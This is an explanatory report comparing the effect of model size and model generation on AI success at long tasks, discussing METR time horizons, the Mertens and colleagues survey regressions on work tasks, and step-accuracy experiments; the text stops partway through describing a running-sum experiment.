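# Do larger AI models do better on long tasks? Model size compared with newer generations

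## What are model size, model generation and task duration?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions, write programs and do office work. Developers can get a better model by making the network larger or by building a newer generation with better data and training methods. They usually do both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

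This report asks whether a bigger model helps as much as a newer one on long tasks, such as those that take a competent person a day. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that on work tasks the advantage of larger models shrinks as the tasks get longer, while the advantage of newer models persists. Some other experiments suggest that size matters a great deal for long tasks. Many AI forecasts start from the growth of computing power, so forecasters who use this approach need to know how much the extra computing improves performance on day-long tasks.

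### Size and training compute

Model size is the number of parameters in a model, which are the values inside the network that training adjusts. A "70B" model has 70 billion parameters. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token (a word or a piece of one). A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total.

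"Size" without further qualification means total parameters. Mertens and colleagues also use the term that way, so they class OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as "large" and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 70B as "small", even though the Llama model does roughly fourteen times as much arithmetic on each token. GPT-OSS-120B has about 120 billion parameters but activates only 5.1 billion per token.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a dense model a rule of thumb gives it:

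training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from two stages. To predict the next token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares the rule with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 2 models and finds that the count is 1.12 times the estimate for the 7B model and 1.20 times for the 70B model. These errors are small compared with the differences in compute between models, which are often factors of ten or a hundred. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the number of active parameters.

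A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and text. By one of its methods, a 67-billion-parameter model should train on about 1.7 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 67 billion × 1.7 trillion, or about 6.8 × 10²³, operations. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly seventy times what the same method recommends for that size, takes 9 × 10²³ operations. The second model is less than a sixth of the size of the first but takes about 30% more compute. A developer might well choose it because a small model is cheaper to run. Parameters and tokens "compete for the same training budget" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so training compute can rise without a rise in model size.

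### What changes between generations

A generation is a set of models that came out in the same period and share broadly similar methods. Studies often use release date as a proxy for generation. Llama 2 70B, for example, is from the same generation as the smaller Llama 2 7B and is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, which is from a later generation. Such clean comparisons are uncommon because a new generation usually changes many things at once.

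Some of the changes are to pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and include more text, better filtering and a different network design. Others are to later phases, such as reinforcement learning. In this phase the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

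Reinforcement learning also uses compute that the pretraining sum leaves out. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts it separately, as the compute used to generate the attempts, run a reference model over them and update the parameters. So a newer model can have the same size and pretraining text as its predecessor but take more compute to train.

Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This raises inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. A 10-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations, the same as a dense 400-billion-parameter model that replies directly in 500 tokens. A small model that reasons at length can therefore use more compute per answer than a large model that replies directly.

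Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The smaller model picks up some of what the larger one learned, but its parameter count and training compute don't include those of the larger model. If a new small model beats an old large one, the reason may be better methods, distillation from a larger model, or both.

New generations are often bigger, so a comparison by release date measures the effect of size together with everything else that changed. Researchers put better methods and more computing on one scale by using effective compute, which is the training compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If a model took 10²⁴ operations to train, and older methods would have needed five times as many to match it, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

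### Measuring tasks in human time

Task duration is the time an experienced person needs for a task. It is not the time the model runs, which is typically several times shorter when the model succeeds, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, and the best-known measurements of this kind are its own. The original paper, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives a feel for the scale:

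| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

To get these times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs nine, the geometric mean is three hours, while an ordinary average would be five. METR researcher David Rein explained in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that some people take far longer than others and that METR does not want them to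 dominate the figure. He also acknowledged that failed attempts carry information about difficulty, which this procedure discards.

Many tasks have no usable measured human time, so an expert's estimate is used instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this is the case for 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's suite. The share is far higher among the long tasks, which are the ones that matter here. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true duration, so a task estimated at eight hours could plausibly take two hours or thirty-two. Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks far longer than those in the original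 suite.

Task duration also depends heavily on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense is best read as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

Mertens and colleagues asked workers with at least six months in an occupation how long a given task would take, in most cases after the workers had read the models' answers. Most replies fell between one and ten hours. These durations cover a much wider range of jobs than METR's, but they are recollections and judgements rather than timed measurements, so an hour in their data may not equal an hour in METR's.

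The parts of a long task, in this sense, have to depend on one another. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. Some experimenters measure length by the number of steps a model has to complete in order, instead of by human time. Their basic quantity is step accuracy, the chance that the model carries out one step correctly.

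### The success-duration curve

With a duration for every task and a record of successes and failures, researchers can fit a curve that gives a model's chance of success at each duration T:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₁₀ T)))

The formula is easier to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. In these units the curve is a straight line:

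log-odds of success = a + b log₁₀ T

Here a sets the height of the line. It is the log-odds at a duration of one unit, say one hour, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The slope b is the change in log-odds each time the task gets ten times longer, and it is negative because longer tasks are harder. The fitting procedure picks the a and b under which the observed successes and failures are most probable. (Some papers measure the slope per doubling of duration instead. A slope of −0.3 per doubling is about −1.0 per tenfold increase, so slopes from different papers need converting before anyone compares them.)

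The 50% time horizon is the duration at which the curve passes through 50%. Log-odds are 0 there, so a + b log₁₀ T = 0, hence log₁₀ T = −a/b, and

T = 10^(−a/b)

For any other success rate p, setting the log-odds to ln(p/(1−p)) and solving for T gives T = 10^((ln(p/(1−p)) − a)/b).

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on two-hour tasks about half the time on average, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower because tasks of the same length differ in other ways. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

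The straight line is an assumption that fits imperfectly. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend and found that it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

Careless failures on very short tasks can, oddly, lengthen a model's estimated 50% horizon. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task duration. When METR replaced the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

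Uncertainty about human times also makes the absolute horizons less reliable, but it has little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time of horizons across successive releases changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

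### Rotation and parallel shift

A better model's curve can differ from a weaker model's by a parallel shift or a rotation. In a parallel shift, the log-odds are higher by the same amount at every duration, so only a changes. In a rotation, the slope b changes, so the improvement is larger at some durations than at others.

An invented model has a = 0.5 and a slope of b = −0.5, with T in hours. Two improved versions of it both have a = 1.0, but one keeps the same slope and the other has a steeper slope of −0.75.

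| | Starting model | After a parallel shift | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 6-minute tasks | 73% | 82% | 85% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 62% | 73% | 73% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% time horizon | 10 hours | 100 hours | 22 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 18 minutes |

On one-hour tasks nobody could tell the two improved models apart. At ten hours the rotated model has kept about half of its gain, and at a hundred hours it has none left. (Even the parallel shift does not add the same number of percentage points everywhere. It adds 9 points on the shortest tasks and 12 on the longest, because a given step in log-odds moves the percentage most near 50%.)

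A fit can detect a rotation only if it lets the slope differ between models. METR's usual method gives each model its own slope, but METR found that a single slope for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this. A shared slope is a sensible choice for estimating horizons from noisy data, but it forces every difference between models to be a parallel shift, so it cannot show whether size helps less on long tasks.

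The upper rows of the table show how often the model succeeds at a fixed task duration, while the two bottom rows show how long a task it can manage at a fixed success rate. The same improvement can look very different on these two measures. The parallel shift raises success on ten-hour tasks by 12 percentage points, which sounds moderate, but it also multiplies the 50% horizon by ten, which sounds enormous.

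The gap comes from the slope. Raising the line by c units of log-odds multiplies the horizon by 10^(c/|b|), where b is the slope. The same shift of 0.5 would multiply the horizon by about 3 if the slope were −1, and by 100 if it were −0.25. Mertens and colleagues point out that on an almost flat curve, a tiny rise in success rates would lengthen the horizon enormously while automating practically nothing. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

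With the horizontal reading, the ranking of two models can even depend on which success rate is used. The model with the parallel shift has a much longer 50% horizon than the rotated model, at 100 hours against 22. But the rotated model has the longer 80% horizon, at 18 minutes against 10, because the 80% point falls among short tasks, where the rotated model's advantage is greatest.

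## What happens to the advantage of size as work tasks get longer?

On ordinary work tasks, larger models lose more than half of their advantage as task length increases from minutes to a week, while newer models keep theirs. Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group found this in a survey that collected 60,845 ratings of answers written by 41 language models.

Mertens and colleagues used the survey mainly to test whether AI reaches new work tasks in "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". In crashing waves, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so each improvement in AI suddenly brings a narrow band of tasks within reach. They found the gentler fall of a rising tide, where each improvement helps a little on almost every task. They also split the models by size and release date to see how each kind of progress moves the curve of success against task duration.

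### How the survey worked

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. OpenAI's GPT-4 selected the tasks on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote concrete cases of each task, called "instances", of about 150 words each. Every instance had to contain all the information needed and require only a text reply. The July 2026 version of the study covers 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

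In a five-minute task, a waiter has to split a restaurant bill into three checks, with a happy-hour discount and separate tax rates for food and alcohol. A four-hour task is to prepare a status presentation on a software project that is running late. A one-week task is to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm, with a $150,000 budget, three shifts and a union to consider.

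The models were released between June 2023 and August 2025, so the survey includes none from the past year. All received the same prompt, which set a limit of 700 words. American workers with experience in the occupation then read five models' answers to the same instance, without being told an AI had written them, and scored each from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. A 7 means it is minimally sufficient as it stands, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior.

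Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or more as a success, and 60% of the answers reached it. The median task took 2.75 hours, according to the workers. A tenth of the tasks took half an hour or less, and a tenth took 25 hours or more.

Because online surveys attract careless respondents, the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than one of four attention checks. They discarded and re-collected about 43% of the data they first gathered. About 41% of the remaining ratings come from people who failed exactly one check, but the slope of success against duration in that group (−0.272) is close to the slope among people who failed none (−0.267).

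### Separating size from release date

Mertens and colleagues class 20 models as large (more than 100 billion parameters) and 21 as small. Separate fits of success against task duration give slopes, per tenfold increase in duration, of −0.32 for the large models and −0.23 for the small ones. The large models start well ahead on short tasks, but their curve falls faster, so the gap narrows as tasks get longer.

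The researchers also divide the same 41 models into 25 new models, from 2025, and 16 old models, from 2023 and 2024. The two groups have almost identical slopes, −0.269 for the new models and −0.275 for the old, so the new models' lead is about the same at every duration.

These separate comparisons mix the effects of size and better methods, because the large models in the sample also tend to be newer. In the published lists, 14 of the 20 large models date from 2025, compared with 11 of the 21 small ones. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from better methods, and vice versa. A joint regression separates the two by estimating both effects at once. It essentially compares large models with small ones from the same period, and new models with old ones of the same size class.

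With x for the base-10 logarithm of the task's duration in minutes, the fitted equation is:

log-odds of success = 0.636 − 0.242x + (0.480 − 0.097x if large) + (0.247 + 0.028x if new)

| Term | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Old small model: log-odds on a one-minute task | 0.636 | 0.058 |
| Old small model: slope | −0.242 | 0.025 |
| Added by being large, on a one-minute task | 0.480 | 0.058 |
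| Change in slope from being large | −0.097 | 0.024 |
| Added by being new, on a one-minute task | 0.247 | 0.061 |
| Change in slope from being new | 0.028 | 0.026 |

The change in slope from being large is four times its standard error (95% confidence interval about −0.14 to −0.05), so chance is a poor explanation for it. The change in slope from being new is about the size of its standard error (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.08), so the data fit either a perfectly parallel shift between generations or a generational advantage that grows somewhat on longer tasks.

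The two estimates probably differ, although one being statistically significant and the other not doesn't prove it. The gap between them is 0.125, more than three times its standard error of about 0.035 (the square root of 0.024² + 0.026²). This is only a rough check, because that standard error assumes the estimates are independent, and they are unlikely to be fully so.

Including size and generation in the same regression mainly changes the estimated level of newer models' advantage. When Mertens and colleagues compare new and old models without regard to size, being new adds 0.356 on a one-minute task. When they account for size, it adds 0.247, so nearly a third of newer models' apparent advantage on very short tasks comes from their being larger. The joint regression hardly changes the effect of being large on the slope, which goes from −0.092 to −0.097.

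Mertens and colleagues also checked the parallel shift using only frontier models, the best available in each quarter, and exact release dates instead of a two-way split. Each additional year adds about 0.35 to the log-odds on a one-minute task. The slope changes by 0.027 per year with a standard error of 0.031, so again there is no clear sign of rotation.

### What the coefficients mean in success rates

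For a 10-minute task, the base-10 logarithm of the length is 1, so an old small model's log-odds of success are 0.636 − 0.242 = 0.394, which is a 59.7% chance. An old large model's log-odds are higher by 0.480 − 0.097 = 0.383, which brings them to 0.777 and raises the chance by 8.8 percentage points to 68.5%. A new small model's log-odds are higher than the old small model's by 0.247 + 0.028 = 0.275, which raises the chance by 6.4 points.

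The table repeats this for longer tasks. Its figures are calculated from the regression coefficients and do not appear in the paper.

| Task duration | Old small model | Gain from being large | Gain from being new | Large and new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 59.7% | +8.8 points | +6.4 points | 74.1% |
| 1 hour | 55.1% | +7.4 points | +7.2 points | 69.2% |
| 8 hours | 49.7% | +5.5 points | +8.0 points | 62.9% |
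| 40 hours | 45.5% | +3.8 points | +8.5 points | 57.7% |

The gain from size falls by more than half between a 10-minute task and a 40-hour one. Size still helps on week-long tasks in this survey, but much less than a newer generation does. The fitted lines for large and small models would meet only at about 1,500 hours, far beyond the data, in which 99% of tasks take less than about 120 hours.

The gain from being a newer model rises slightly down the table, partly because of the 0.028 term, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If that term were zero, being newer would add about 6 points at every duration in the table.

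The two gains are equal where 0.480 − 0.097x = 0.247 + 0.028x, which gives x = 1.864, or about 73 minutes. Being large adds more than being new on tasks shorter than this, and less on longer tasks. The 73-minute figure depends on how far apart the groups are. If the survey's large models had been ten times larger, size would presumably have added more at every duration, and the two gains would have been equal at a longer task length.

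The result also doesn't depend on measuring the advantage in log-odds. All the success rates here lie between 45% and 75%, where log-odds convert to percentage points at a fairly constant rate, and the advantage of size shrinks on either scale. (The same coefficients look very different when they are turned into task lengths, which matters for the comparison with step-counting experiments.)

### Stricter standards and the earlier version

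A score of 7 is a modest standard, but Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the joint regression for answers that scored at least 8 and for those that scored 9.

| | Score of 7 or more | Score of 8 or more | Score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in slope from being large (standard error) | −0.097 (0.024) | −0.083 (0.024) | −0.077 (0.028) |
| Change in slope from being new (standard error) | 0.028 (0.026) | 0.027 (0.026) | 0.031 (0.030) |
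| Gain from being large, 10 minutes | 8.8 points | 8.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Gain from being large, 40 hours | 3.8 points | 3.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gain from being new, 10 minutes | 6.4 points | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Gain from being new, 40 hours | 8.5 points | 8.4 points | 7.2 points |

The gains in points are again calculated from the coefficients, for an old small model. For superior answers, being new helps more than being large at almost all task lengths. The task length above which being new helps more falls from 73 minutes to 27 minutes at a score of 8 and to about one minute at a score of 9. Size seems to do more to make poor answers acceptable than to make acceptable answers excellent, at least between these two groups of models.

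Mertens and colleagues had already found the size result in their April 2026 version, with only 17,205 ratings. Large models then had a slope of −0.36 and small ones −0.26. In the joint regression, being large changed the slope by −0.099 (standard error 0.046), and being new changed it by 0.020 (standard error 0.047). Since then, the main estimate for size has barely moved, while the sample has more than tripled and the standard error has halved. At the strictest standard, the estimate moved more, from −0.139 to −0.077.

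The July data extend the April data, so they are not an independent replication, but they help address a concern about answer order. In the early rounds, workers saw the five answers in a fixed order, which could have favoured some models over others. Those rounds supplied about three quarters of the April ratings but only a fifth of the July ratings. If the fixed order had produced the size result, that result should have weakened as the share of randomised ratings grew.

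### Why might size help less on long tasks?

Mertens and colleagues suggest that even if a long task consists of a series of short ones, a model may need additional training, such as reinforcement learning, to combine them. If so, a larger model would do each short task better but would not be much better at combining them, while newer training methods would help with both.

They did not test this explanation. That would require models of the same size that differ only in how much training they had in multi-step work. One pair on the list of models is suggestive, because DeepSeek made R1 by applying further reinforcement learning to the base network of DeepSeek-V3. If the explanation is right, R1 should have a flatter curve than V3. The new models as a group, which had more of this training, should probably have a somewhat flatter curve too. The 0.028 estimate for that group leans in this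 direction, but not by enough to count as support.

In April, Mertens and colleagues also mentioned the possibility that small and large models differ in release date and performance. The July version omits this.

The study's own theoretical model makes the size result a little puzzling. It treats a task as a chain of critical actions in which a single fatal error ruins the outcome:

- A task of duration T requires N = N₀ × T^γ critical actions. The exponent γ describes how quickly the chain grows as tasks get longer.
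- A model gets through B critical actions before its first fatal error. B varies from attempt to attempt, and its logarithm follows a bell-like (logistic) distribution with centre η and spread σ.
- The model succeeds if B is at least N.

It follows that

log-odds of success = (η − log₁₀ N₀)/σ − (γ/σ) log₁₀ T

In this equation, a more capable model has a higher η, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. This fits the finding for newer generations. The slope is −γ/σ, and γ depends only on the tasks, which are the same for large and small models. So if large models have a steeper slope, their σ must be smaller. The published estimates imply that it is about 29% smaller (1 − 0.242/0.339).

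On this reading, large models are more predictable. The number of steps they complete varies less between attempts, so they fail less often on short tasks but also succeed by luck less often on long ones. Another possible explanation is that models lack training in how to combine subtasks, and the two can't be distinguished using the survey results. The chain-of-errors model also may not describe what happens when a language model writes a 700-word answer.

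### Does "large" really mean large?

The size comparison splits models into just two groups, at 100 billion parameters, so Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2 with 72 billion both count as small. This split cannot show whether the advantage on long tasks fades steadily as models grow or changes abruptly around 100 billion. The survey includes Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Comparing models within that family would be cleaner but much noisier, because each model has around 1,500 ratings.

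The cut also leaves some effect of size in the comparison between generations. Among the small models with known sizes, the old ones average 39 billion parameters and the new ones about 16 billion. The regression doesn't account for the new models' smaller size, so the survey probably understates how much new methods contribute. But if size matters most on short tasks, the understatement is mainly there, which makes the generational advantage appear to hold up better than it does as tasks get longer. The published tables don't contain enough information to calculate how large this distortion is.

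Of the 41 models, 21 are proprietary, and their developers generally don't publish parameter counts, so Mertens and colleagues had to judge size from each model's place in its maker's product range. They class OpenAI's o4-mini as large but its GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini as small. A few random misclassifications would make the two groups more alike and the effect of size look weaker than it is.

The large and small models also differ systematically in who makes them. Proprietary models make up 13 of the 20 large models but only 8 of the 21 small ones, so the size comparison is partly a comparison between leading companies' flagship products and freely downloadable models. Those also differ in their training data and in how much they have been refined. If refinement helps mostly on short tasks, it would also make the large models' advantage shrink as tasks get longer.

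GPT-OSS-120B counts as large only because the classification uses total parameters. With a cutoff of 100 billion active parameters, it would count as small, and so would Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, which each activate 17 billion. This could matter if knowledge depends mainly on total parameters while careful work on a long problem depends more on the computation per token. The results would then show that stored knowledge helps less on long tasks, but not whether more computation per token helps. The study has no regression on active parameters that could test this.

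Reasoning models raise a separate problem. The survey includes five models known for reasoning at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 in its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. All five are new and four are large. If reasoning helps especially on long tasks, it should have made the large group look better there, so the true effect of size alone would fade even faster than estimated as tasks get longer. The problem is more serious for the comparison between generations, because the advantage of the 2025 models may come largely from reasoning, and therefore from more inference compute. The regression has no term to separate this from other improvements.

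The regression also assumes that being large changes the log-odds of success by the same amount for old and new models. Only six of the models are both old and large. If the effect of size on long tasks has changed since 2025, the estimates average the earlier and later effects, and the last column of the success-rate table, for models that are both large and new, is the least reliable.

Finally, the standard errors are probably too small for drawing conclusions about large models in general. They account for the similarity among each worker's five ratings, but not for the fact that all 60,845 ratings cover the same 41 models. More ratings would make the comparison between these 20 large models and 21 small ones more precise, but a few unusual models in either group could still skew the result.

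### Are the long tasks really long?

In this survey, an instance counts as long because a person would need a long time to think it through and write it up, not because the model works for a long time. The model reads a short description and writes a single answer. It cannot open a file, run a calculation in a spreadsheet or ask the client a question, and it never has to recover from a mistake it made hours earlier. The instance writers were told to create scenarios that a good response could cover in no more than three pages.

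The survey also gives the model all the information it needs. Murray cautions in *How will AI automation hit*, an article published by MIT's business school, that in practice the information may be incomplete or difficult to integrate. Finding the information is often much of the work on a real project, and that part probably grows as projects get longer.

The most obvious possible flaw is the 700-word limit, which is very little for a week's work. Mertens and colleagues reply that the limit rarely forced a model to stop, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words. They add that if the limit did hurt, it should have hurt most on long tasks, which would have made the curve steeper, not flatter.

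This is a fair defence of the flat curve, but it doesn't fully defend the size result. The models planned their answers to fit the limit. A large model that could have written a detailed and correct 15-page programme had to produce a sketch, and sketches by large and small models may look similar. So the limit could have hidden an advantage that larger models have on long tasks.

Similar doubts apply to the grading. A worker can check in a minute whether a restaurant bill adds up, but can't check whether a nine-month training programme would work. If grading long tasks involves more guesswork, every real difference between models will look smaller on those tasks.

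The comparison between generations serves as a control. New and old models wrote under the same word limit and the same workers graded them, yet the gap between them did not narrow on long tasks, so the limit and the grading did not erase all differences between models. They could explain the size result only if they hid the strengths of larger models but not those of newer ones. That could happen if newer models are better at writing concise, well-organised answers that impress a reader who can't check the substance. The survey can't rule this out, since the workers judged only the text.

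Long tasks also come from different jobs than short ones. The average task takes 21 hours in architecture and engineering and 20 hours in computing and mathematics, but only 1.3 hours in healthcare support. The advantage of size might therefore appear to shrink with duration only because it is smaller in engineering than in healthcare. When Mertens and colleagues compare tasks within the same occupation, the overall slope flattens from −0.24 to −0.17, so differences between occupations account for roughly 30% of it. The size regressions don't control for occupation. Adding that control would be easy and is probably the most useful check the existing data allow.

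### Why is the curve so much flatter than METR's?

Across all models and tasks, the survey's slope is −0.27. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same method to the software and research tasks of Kwa and colleagues at METR, the slope was −1.08. If the success rate starts at 60%, making a task ten times longer lowers it by about 7 percentage points on the survey's slope and about 26 on METR's. Given this large gap, the survey may not measure duration well enough to support any conclusion about long tasks.

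Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost never fail. These might steepen the curve, but METR's slope is still −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's data between 2 and 30 minutes, but this doesn't explain much either, because only about a tenth of the survey's tasks are that short.

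The researchers also checked whether pooling 41 models had flattened the curve, since averaging steep curves that fall in different places produces a flatter one. When they fitted a curve to each model separately, all but a few were no steeper than the pooled curve, and even the steeper ones were much flatter than METR's.

They think the more important explanation is that the tasks differ in kind. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, such as finding a particular bug, while the survey's tasks often allow many acceptable responses. METR (2026) offers some support in a note saying that its time-horizon method doesn't suit every set of tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly track the hours of work. The note's author, who helped write the original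 time-horizon paper, doesn't know why.

The form of the test may be the reason. In METR's tests, a model works on its own towards a result that a program usually scores as right or wrong, whereas in the survey it writes one answer and a person decides whether that is good enough. The subject matter alone can't be the reason. If software work were inherently hard to sustain, the survey's computing and mathematics tasks should have a noticeably steeper slope than the rest, but their slope of −0.29 is hardly steeper.

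That leaves errors in the reported durations. If a worker says four hours for a task that really takes one, the task lands in the wrong place on the horizontal axis, and many such errors flatten the fitted line. Mertens and colleagues simulated this. They started from METR's slope of −1.08, added random errors to their durations and refitted the curve, and found that the slope fell to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. They call that implausibly large. (They also compared durations that workers gave before and after reading the answers, and the slopes were −0.262 and −0.270.)

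The factor of 5.5 looks high next to the errors in METR's expert estimates, which METR models with a spread that implies a median error of about a factor of 2. But the simulation probably makes the survey look less vulnerable to errors than it is, because it treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them. The reported durations already contain errors, so the real durations must vary less than the reported ones.

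Errors in the reported durations multiply a slope by approximately the share of the variance in log duration that is real. A tenth of those durations are half an hour or less and a tenth are 25 hours or more, which gives a variance of about 2.3 in natural logarithms. For errors to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, only a quarter of that variance can be real. On this rough calculation, the remaining 1.75 would be error, which corresponds to a median error of a factor of about 2.4, not 5.5.

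Even so, errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If three quarters of the variance were error, the true lengths of the middle 80% of tasks would differ only about sevenfold, which is hard to believe when the tasks range from restaurant bills to nine-month training programmes. With errors as large as METR's, the survey's true slope would be about −0.5, which is twice as steep as the published figure but still half as steep as METR's slope.

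These errors make the survey understate how quickly the advantage of size fades as tasks get longer. Each worker gave one duration for a task and rated five models' answers to it, so a wrong duration affects large and small models alike. The errors flatten both curves in the same proportion, which shrinks the difference between their slopes by that proportion too. If the errors are as large as METR's, the true change in slope from being large would be about −0.18 instead of −0.097.

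## Why do step-counting experiments favour larger models?

In some experiments, a long task is a chain of easy steps, and a single wrong step spoils the result. Larger models do better on these chains because they make fewer errors per step, and a small difference in the error rate adds up over many steps. The best-known evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which larger models completed much longer chains than smaller ones, even though nearly all the models got the first step right.

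This result partly disagrees with what Mertens and colleagues found on work tasks, although much of the apparent disagreement disappears when both studies are measured in the same direction.

### How small gains in step accuracy compound

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened on the steps before. The chance of two correct steps in a row is p × p, and the chance of H correct steps in a row is p^H. The horizon for a success rate s is the H at which this chance has fallen to s:

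p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, ln(s) is −0.693. With a step accuracy of 99%, ln(p) is −0.01005, and the horizon is about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
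| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An extra tenth of a percentage point of per-step accuracy adds only about 8 steps for a model at 99%, but it adds 347 for a model at 99.8%. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress seems to slow when it is measured on single steps. A model that goes from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% makes a smaller gain the second time on such a test, yet its horizon doubles each time.

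The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant throughout the task, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects its errors. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration, and step accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiment.

Error correction can let the same model complete much longer tasks. If a model makes three independent attempts at each step with 99% accuracy, and the majority answer wins, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%. The 50% horizon then rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies this approach by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way.

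*Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) found that the ability to avoid errors was only partially correlated with the ability to recover from them. Some smaller models recovered well even though they couldn't sustain especially long chains.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail on long tasks because they can't plan, lack knowledge, or make mistakes while carrying out a plan they already have. So they supplied the plan and the knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that gave a number between −99 and 99 for each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. For example, if the total is 40 and the next word is worth −15, the right reply is 25.

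The main comparison used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and each made 100 runs. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

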